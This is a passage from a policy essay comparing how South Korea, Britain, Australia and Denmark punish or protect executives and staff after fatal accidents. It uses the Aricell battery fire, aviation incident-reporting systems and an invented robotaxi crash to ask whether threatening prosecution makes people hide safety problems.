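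Construction companies responded to the Act by appointing chief safety officers and setting up or enlarging safety departments. Across the economy, the share of workplaces carrying out risk assessments rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 71.8% in 2023, as Kyunghyang Shinmun reported, though some of the increase may have come before the Act. A study described in Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes* found that companies in accident-prone industries scored worse on environmental and social measures after the Act. The researchers thought the cost of complying had left less money for other things. If companies were spending that much on compliance, weak enforcement cannot be the whole reason deaths did not fall more.

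### Aricell

On 24 June 2024, lithium batteries exploded at the Aricell factory in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and the fire killed 23 workers, 18 of them foreign nationals. Prosecutors said the company had ignored repeated warnings. Batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, and another caught fire two days before the disaster. Aricell moved other batteries made at the same time as that one into the work area and stacked them, according to 최 (2026), *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*.

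In September 2025 a court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, a senior executive, to 15 years in prison each. In April 2026 an appeal court cut Park's sentence to four years and his son's to seven, after overturning some charges and taking account of settlements with the bereaved families (Jung, 2026, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*). The Supreme Court upheld the shorter terms on 20 October, along with an 800 million won fine for the company.

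Partitions stood between the exit and the second-floor area where 21 of the victims were found, but the appeal court read the regulations as requiring an emergency exit for each building, not each floor. Some relatives considered the outcome unjust, and the families were considering a constitutional complaint, according to Lim (2026), *Bereaved families protest Supreme Court's decision*. Reducing a sentence because of a settlement encourages executives to compensate families quickly, but an executive who can afford to settle may then spend less time in prison than one who cannot.

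The son's longer sentence came from older laws on negligence and workplace safety, so South Korea could already imprison managers for fatal carelessness. The new Act helped prosecutors hold the father liable. The Supreme Court held that the responsible executive is whoever really runs the business and has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, whatever their title. A safety chief can take on the duty only if they have comparable authority and the final say within an assigned budget. Aricell had no safety chief with those powers, so the duty was the father's.

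In the invented taxi crash, a Korean prosecutor would therefore start with the chief executive, not the manager who ignored the engineer's warning. The prosecutor would ask whether the chief executive had set up a working procedure for getting such warnings to someone with the power to act on them. The Act would not cover the manager unless he had the required authority, but prosecutors could still charge him with negligence.

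The case took 28 months from the fire to the final judgment, compared with 13 years in the Gree dehumidifier case. Fines are also a weak deterrent for a company like Aricell. In 2024 it had revenue of about 2.6 billion won and an operating loss of 4.2 billion, so it could not have paid a fine in proportion to 23 deaths.

### Paperwork for the boss's defence

Six weeks after the Act took effect, a safety manager at a construction site said the only thing that had increased was the paperwork his headquarters required. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported that staff were preparing files to protect executives from prosecution after an accident. Complaints so soon after a new law are weak evidence of its lasting effects, but the way courts applied it gave companies a reason to concentrate on documents. In the 29 guilty verdicts up to the end of 2024,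 the companies most often lacked two things that a consultant can write in a week: a procedure for finding and fixing hazards (24 cases) and criteria for assessing safety managers (22 cases).

The Aricell judgment should make such documents less useful. The company had rules for assessing risks, but the Supreme Court found them inadequate because they did not deal specifically with the danger of making lithium batteries. Aricell had also stopped carrying out the assessments in 2023. The lawyer Jeong (2026) drew a similar lesson from earlier acquittals, in which courts had looked for proof that companies did what their documents described. A robotaxi company would have to show that someone had assessed the danger to pedestrians near roadworks and acted on the result, not just that it had a general policy on software faults.

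Even an executive who sincerely tries to prevent accidents may fail when they depend on what workers do. In *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, Park and Hahn (2024) used game theory to show that increasing executives' responsibility does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the analysis must include executives' control over workers.

Suppose, in an example not taken from their model, that a frightened executive installs guards that would halve a factory's accidents if everyone worked as before. Workers who feel safer may then stop switching off machines before clearing a jam, which could cancel the benefit. If supervisors can make them keep switching the machines off, the full benefit remains. This objection is weaker for automated vehicles, because a company has much more control over driving software than over the habits of a thousand workers, but it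 still applies to test drivers.

### Tougher sentences and fines linked to profit

In September 2026 the Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission considered its first draft guidelines for offences under the Act. The basic range for a death would be 18 months to four years in prison, rising to up to 15 years for the worst cases. The guidelines would not bind judges, and by late October the commission had not set a date for adopting them. Korean judges can also suspend sentences of up to three years, which covers more than half of the basic range, so some people sentenced within it might not go to prison.

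An editorial in 파이낸셜뉴스, *중대재해 최대 15년, 세게 벌 준다고 사고 못 막아* (2026), argued that harsher punishment would not stop accidents. Two months later, on 24 November, a court gave the former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel a suspended two-year sentence. *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 '집유'…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* (김, 2026) reported that five workers had died at the company's Gunsan plant since the Act took effect.

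Employers and unions want opposite reforms, but both say that punishment under the Act has mostly missed the largest companies. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, argued in Asia Business Daily that punishment fell mainly on the heads of small firms with little money or staff. A construction union said at the start of 2025 that no large builder with repeated accidents had yet been punished.

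Parliament has since turned to penalties on companies. On 1 October 2026 it passed an amendment to a separate workplace safety law that allows the government to fine a company up to 5% of its operating profit if breaches of safety duties kill three or more workers within a year. If the company made no profit, or if 5% is less than 3 billion won, the fine can be up to 3 billion won. Opponents warned that the measures could bankrupt companies and destroy jobs, and a supporter replied that very few companies had three such deaths in a year, according to 김 (2026), *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*.

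The supporter's reply also shows how limited the measure is. In *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*, 최 (2026) found only one workplace with at least three deaths from 2019 to 2023 in a recent official list of offenders. But a large company could face a much higher fine than before. Hyundai Motor made an operating profit of about 14 trillion won in 2024, so the new maximum of 5% would be about 700 billion won, 140 times the highest corporate fine under the 2021 Act. The new fine applies to the deaths of workers, so a carmaker would not face it over pedestrians killed by its driving software.

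### The fall in 2026

Deaths finally fell sharply in 2026. In the first nine months of 2025 the ministry counted 457, up 3.2% from a year earlier and the first rise since the series began, according to Financial News' *Stopping Repeated Industrial Accidents Before They Happen* (2026). In the same months of 2026 there were 366, a fall of 20%, according to 뉴스토마토's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026). Construction deaths fell by 60. Manufacturing deaths rose by 13, but they would have fallen slightly without a fire in Daejeon and an explosion at Hanwha Aerospace, which together killed 19 people.

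This improvement followed the 15-year prison sentences in the Aricell case, but the government had also declared a "war" on industrial accidents and stepped up inspections, which have better evidence behind them than prison does. Deaths fell by 11.8% in the first half of 2026, according to 양 (2026), *상반기 산업재해 사망 253명…역대 최대 감소에도 대형 제조업서↑*. The two sets of figures together imply a larger fall, of about a third, from July to September, after the appeal court had cut the Aricell sentences. Three months is too short a period to prove anything, but the pattern fits inspections at least as well as fear of prison.

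### Britain: only the organisation is guilty

Britain took the opposite approach in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which created an offence that no individual can be guilty of, even for helping to commit it. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management's role was a substantial part of that breach. The duties include those a company owes when it supplies goods or uses vehicles, so the offence could apply to the maker or operator of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. A court can impose an unlimited fine, order the company to fix the problem and make it publicise its conviction.

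Individuals can still face separate charges of gross negligence manslaughter or health and safety offences. The cases against a company and its directors often proceed together, and prosecutors may get only one conviction. The manufacturer Lion Steel pleaded guilty in 2012 after a worker fell through a factory roof, and was fined £480,000. The cases against its directors ended without convictions.

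The government had expected the 2007 Act to produce about 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, but it led to only about 30 convictions in its first dozen years, mostly of small and medium-sized companies. In the first case, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings was fined £385,000 after a young geologist died in a collapsed trench. Small firms are still the easiest to convict, although Parliament had meant the new test to make it easier to convict large ones.

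Deaths fell after the Act took effect in April 2008. Britain recorded about 230 worker deaths in the year before and about 150 in the year to March 2010, a much steeper fall than South Korea's. But the British fall came during a severe recession and before the first conviction under the Act, in 2011. In January 2009 another law also let courts imprison individuals for more health and safety offences. There appears to be no sound study that separates the effects of these changes, so the British figures don't show whether it is better to punish firms or their managers.

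### Australia: prison for company officers

The Australian Capital Territory created an offence of industrial manslaughter in 2004, but nobody had been convicted of it by 2017. That year, Queensland passed its own law after several workplace accidents and a 2016 disaster at the Dreamworld theme park, where a pump failed on a water ride, two rafts collided and four visitors died. The new offence did not apply to earlier deaths, so prosecutors charged the park's operator under existing safety law, and a court fined it A$3.6 million.

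By the end of 2024 every Australian state had an industrial manslaughter offence. In Queensland a senior officer whose negligence causes a worker's death faces up to 20 years in prison. In Victoria, where the offence also covers the deaths of members of the public, the maximum is 25 years. Because companies also face fines of many millions of dollars, even a clear fall in deaths would not show whether the fines or the threat of prison had caused it.

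Convictions have been rare and have mostly involved small businesses. Brisbane Auto Recycling became the first company convicted of industrial manslaughter in Queensland after a reversing forklift crushed a worker in 2019. A court fined it A$3 million and gave its two directors suspended sentences of ten months for the lesser offence of reckless conduct. The first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter there was Jeffrey Owen, a business owner who was driving a forklift when its load fell and killed a friend who was helping him. In 2022 he received five years in prison, suspended after 18 months. Owen caused the death directly, so his case is weak evidence of how the law would treat an executive who had ignored an engineer's report.

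Australia's national rate of worker deaths shows no obvious fall. It was about 1.1 per 100,000 workers in 2018, when most states did not yet have the offence, and about 1.3 in 2024. The states adopted their laws at different times, so researchers could compare early and late adopters, but no sound study of this kind appears to exist. Such a study would need many years of data, because even Queensland has only around 50 worker deaths a year.

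## Does the threat of prosecution make people hide safety problems?

Fear of prosecution probably makes some people hide their mistakes, so a law meant to prevent deaths could leave companies and regulators knowing less about what is going wrong. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where air traffic controllers' reports of their own errors rose from about 15 to 980 in the year after a 2001 law protected those who reported. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase is also evidence for punishing people who stay silent.

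The argument against prosecution is that people report fewer near misses if they fear punishment. Automated machinery becomes safer when people learn from near misses, and many of the reports have to come from people who may have been at fault. Punishment can therefore make the machinery more dangerous, even if it also makes some people more careful.

### The Danish law

In 1997, freedom of information rules forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of the safety reports it received. By 1998 it was getting half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). Air traffic controllers also feared sanctions if they admitted letting two aircraft get too close.

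The new law took effect in August 2001. It made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential, and gave people immunity from prosecution and discipline if they reported an incident within 72 hours. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Anyone who fails to report an incident risks a fine, and leaking a report is an offence.

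The rise from 15 reports to 980 overstates how much more honest controllers became. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Most of the other 900 or so reports concerned things that controllers had not reported before, many of them minor.

Denmark told ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that reports of operational problems, the kind that pilots file, had risen by more than 75% (*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, 2003). Part of that rise may have been a recovery. If these reports had halved after 1996 and stayed at that level, they would have had to double to return to their earlier level.

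Denmark introduced the duty, the secrecy and the immunity together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The drop after 1997 suggests that secrecy matters even when nobody faces prosecution.

### What happens after a prosecution

In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. Julian Moxon of Flight International reported that, according to the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports.

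A court found the three controllers guilty but imposed no punishment, so the fall in reports cannot have been a reaction to a harsh sentence. The prosecution itself seems to have been enough to cause it. However, Eurocontrol was campaigning for laws to protect controllers, and the article gives neither the number of reports nor a comparison with other countries.

Houtman (2009), a former Dutch aviation police officer, collected 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires from pilots, controllers, prosecutors, judges and others for his master's thesis, *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*. He concluded that prosecutions made people less willing to report. But his interviewees seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for staying silent, and they also mentioned shame and the trouble of filing a report. They tended to report incidents that a flight recorder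 or an air traffic control system would reveal anyway.

Some people did not know they could be prosecuted. Houtman asked a 28-year-old pilot about an imaginary mid-air collision, and she said she would tell the police honestly what had happened. She was appalled to learn that her answer might lead to her arrest for involuntary manslaughter. The threat of prosecution cannot make people hide problems if they don't know about it, but one well-publicised trial could make them aware of it.

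*Procedural justice for all* (Woodlock, 2022) surveyed aircraft maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal. Their support for the rules depended more on whether they thought the reporting process was fair than on anxiety about legal consequences. Anxiety mattered most in Portugal. The engineers had some reason to worry, since a Greek court convicted a maintenance engineer of manslaughter after the Helios Airways crash of 2005. An appeal cleared him after an eight-year legal battle.

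The evidence from medicine is weaker. British doctors voiced similar fears after a court convicted the paediatrician Hadiza Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. But there appears to be no sound study of whether clinicians file fewer incident reports after a colleague is prosecuted.

Together, these studies make it likely that prosecuting front-line staff reduces reporting, but they do not show by how much. They also provide little evidence about prosecuting executives. The chance that her chief executive might go to prison gives a controller no obvious reason to hide her own mistake. It could instead lead managers to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, much as Arlen argued that heavy corporate fines discourage companies from investigating themselves.

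### More reports are not the same as fewer accidents

Near misses can reveal a danger before it causes an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge a few weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The crash led to the first national reporting system for aviation in the United States.

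Safety reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists to handle its 980 reports, more than 160 per person. If the number of reports had risen tenfold again, the staff might not have read the important ones.

Danish reports did lead to at least one plausible improvement. They revealed a problem with private aircraft straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives the number of these incidents each year:

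| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

These figures count reports, so the jump in 2003 may mean that the campaign made pilots report more, and the later fall may mean that they lost interest. But the regulator kept receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, which suggests that they didn't lose interest. The runways probably became safer, but nobody has shown that the law reduced accidents in Denmark, where fatal accidents were already too rare for a few years of data to show an effect.

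Safety can improve without more reports. FlightGlobal described a study for Eurocontrol which found that European air traffic management had improved in every area of safety except its rate of incident reporting. Eurocontrol blamed a lack of legal protection for people who report incidents.

Safety depends less on people reporting their own mistakes with self-driving cars than it did with aircraft in 1974, because the cars record their own near misses. If a taxi passes within a metre of a road worker, the company can find the event in its data even if nobody reports it. But the data will not show that an engineer skipped a test because she was tired, or that remote assistants approve requests without looking at the images. Judging by the Dutch interviews, staff will keep quiet about problems the car has not recorded, though they will readily admit those it has.

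### How aviation separates learning from blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets international standards for investigating aircraft accidents. It states that the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. It also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, but a designated authority can release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

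Annex 13 does not stop prosecutors from running their own inquiry, which can conflict with the safety investigation. When a Turkish Airlines plane crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, safety investigators and prosecutors both claimed its flight recorders.

"Just culture" is the rule for which conduct deserves punishment. Under the EU's legal definition, people are not punished for conduct that fits their training and experience, but they can be punished for "gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts". Hiding an incident that a person has a duty to report would normally count as a willful violation.

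One way to apply the rule is the substitution test, from the psychologist James Reason's 1997 decision tree for judging unsafe acts. A person passes if a well-motivated colleague with similar skills could have made the same mistake in the same situation. In the invented taxi crash, the remote assistant who gave one hasty answer would probably pass if other assistants would have answered yes to the same image. The manager who set aside the engineer's warning would probably fail.

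Just culture allows for blame when someone has been reckless, so ICAO's *Introduction to Just Culture* oversimplifies when it tells air traffic staff on one slide, "You can learn or you can blame". However, a person deciding whether to report a mistake cannot be sure how a prosecutor will classify it.

New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to take enforcement action over reported incidents only when someone had been reckless, according to GAIN Working Group E. But carelessness was still an offence under the country's aviation law, and the regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report. Immunity written into law, as in Denmark, is more reassuring than a regulator's promise to be lenient.

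### Britain's incident inspectors

Britain plans to bring the aviation approach to self-driving cars. Part 3 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, and under the Act, establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". The Department for Transport says it will model their work on Annex 13 and on Britain's existing investigators of air, sea and rail accidents. The inspectors will be able to examine near misses as well as crashes.

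The inspectors will be able to demand data, search premises (usually with a warrant) and interview a suspect before the police do. Anyone who obstructs them, or knowingly or recklessly misleads them, will face up to two years in prison. The inspectors will not be able to impose penalties, and their recommendations will not be binding.

The Act limits how the information can be used and shared. An inspector who discloses it without authority, or uses it for another purpose, also faces up to two years in prison. If an inspector questioned the manager at the taxi company, she could not normally pass his answers to the police. The department also plans a "firewall" to stop the regulator that imposes civil sanctions from obtaining the inspectors' evidence.

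The protection has gaps. The inspectors cannot give an opinion on blame in their report, but they can state facts from which readers will infer it. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) give the example of a finding that a driver did not brake until five metres before the incident. The government can also make regulations that allow disclosure or decide whether courts may use the reports and the underlying information. It was still asking for views on disclosure in early 2026, and the inspectors have not started work. Until those regulations exist, a lawyer cannot tell the manager how safe it would be to speak freely.

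The Act also protects the information people disclose, but it doesn't give them immunity. If a British engineer tells an inspector about her mistake, the police can still build a case against her from other evidence. A Danish controller who reports a mistake in time gets immunity for it.

### Rewarding people who speak up

Britain makes it an offence to give regulators false safety information, and the United States has a similar offence. These laws punish concealment, not the original mistake. In theory such penalties increase reporting, because they make silence riskier without making honesty riskier. Denmark, which fines people for silence and gives them immunity for prompt disclosure, is the best real example, and reports rose sharply there. Immunity attracts few people when prosecution is unlikely, which may be why nobody had used the American protection for correcting false reports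 by 2023.

The United States also pays people to report other people's violations. Since 2015, employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships have been able to claim a reward if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The reward is 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. The law protects whistleblowers' identities, with some exceptions, and forbids employers to retaliate.

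NHTSA's first whistleblower award went to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai employee in South Korea. He knew of a defect that could make engines stall or catch fire, and Hyundai had rebuffed him when he raised his concerns internally. In August 2016 he took documents to NHTSA's office. The agency opened two investigations the following May, and in 2020 Hyundai and its sister company Kia accepted civil penalties of $210 million over inaccurate reports and late recalls of 1.6 million vehicles.

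NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination* says that Kim supplied information the agency probably would not have learned otherwise. He had asked for $41.1 million, but the agency gave him $24.3 million, which was the maximum 30% of the $81 million in penalties that the companies had paid by then. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Whistleblower Receives Maximum Award of $24 Million* (2021) quotes Kim as saying he had been "justly compensated for the risks I took".

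The case shows that an insider can expose a defect that a regulator has missed, but not that the reward made Kim come forward or has encouraged many others. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* still listed only his award in March 2026, more than ten years after Congress created the scheme. The agency did not finish the detailed rules until December 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2024), and the delay may have discouraged some people from reporting.

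The rewards also depend on large penalties against companies. An engineer whose warning leads to a quick recall and no penalty gets nothing, though she may have prevented more harm than Kim did. A penalty of $1.5 million, the amount Cruise paid to NHTSA, would bring a reward of $150,000 to $450,000, which might not make up for a ruined career. The remote assistant in the invented crash would not qualify if her employer only ran the taxis and did not make them.

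### One engineer under three rules

Suppose an engineer at the taxi company changes a setting that filters out weak radar signals. A week later she finds that the change made a car pass within a metre of a road worker. Nobody was hurt, and nobody else has noticed. Reporting the mistake would mean some embarrassment and a long meeting, which she would pay $2,000 to avoid. If she says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone will trace the problem to her. Any punishment would be as bad for her as losing $50,000.

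| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish all errors | $52,000 | $5,000 | Silence |
| Punish only concealment | $2,000 | $5,000 | Reporting |
| Punish no one | $2,000 | Nothing | Silence |

If the law punishes all errors, someone who makes one has a strong reason to say nothing. Lawmakers could add a separate penalty for concealment, but it would have to be as bad as losing more than $470,000 for that person to be better off reporting the error.

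If the law punishes no one, staying silent about a mistake saves only $2,000 compared with reporting it. A conscientious engineer would report it anyway, and her company could help by making reports easier to file and thanking the people who send them. Under this rule, reporting depends entirely on her conscience and her employer.

Punishing only concealment gives her a reason to report if the chance of discovery is above 4%. Below that, she is still better off staying silent. The rule suits self-driving cars well because their records make discovery more likely, unless someone can delete those records.

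Immunity does remove one reason to be careful. Suppose that engineers make 100 such errors a year and report 60 of them. Punishing every error might cut the total to 80, but if engineers then reported only 10% of them, hidden errors would rise from 40 to 72. Which policy is safer depends on how many reported errors the company fixes. If it ignores reports, punishment would be safer because it leads to fewer errors.

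The choice is harder if she knew the change needed a safety test and skipped it to finish early. Just culture doesn't protect recklessness, so she would again have a reason to hide what she did. Giving her immunity would lead to more reports, but it would also let people take serious risks and escape punishment by confessing afterwards. It seems better to accept her silence and rely on colleagues, logs and rewards to expose such conduct.

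An offence limited to lying would not cover the manager who ignored the warning, but a Danish-style duty to report known hazards would, because failing to report would be the offence. The Law Commissions thought such a duty too vague for self-driving cars, but Denmark's regulator reduced the vagueness by giving each profession a list of situations it had to report. A British list could include any case in which a car lost track of a pedestrian near roadworks.
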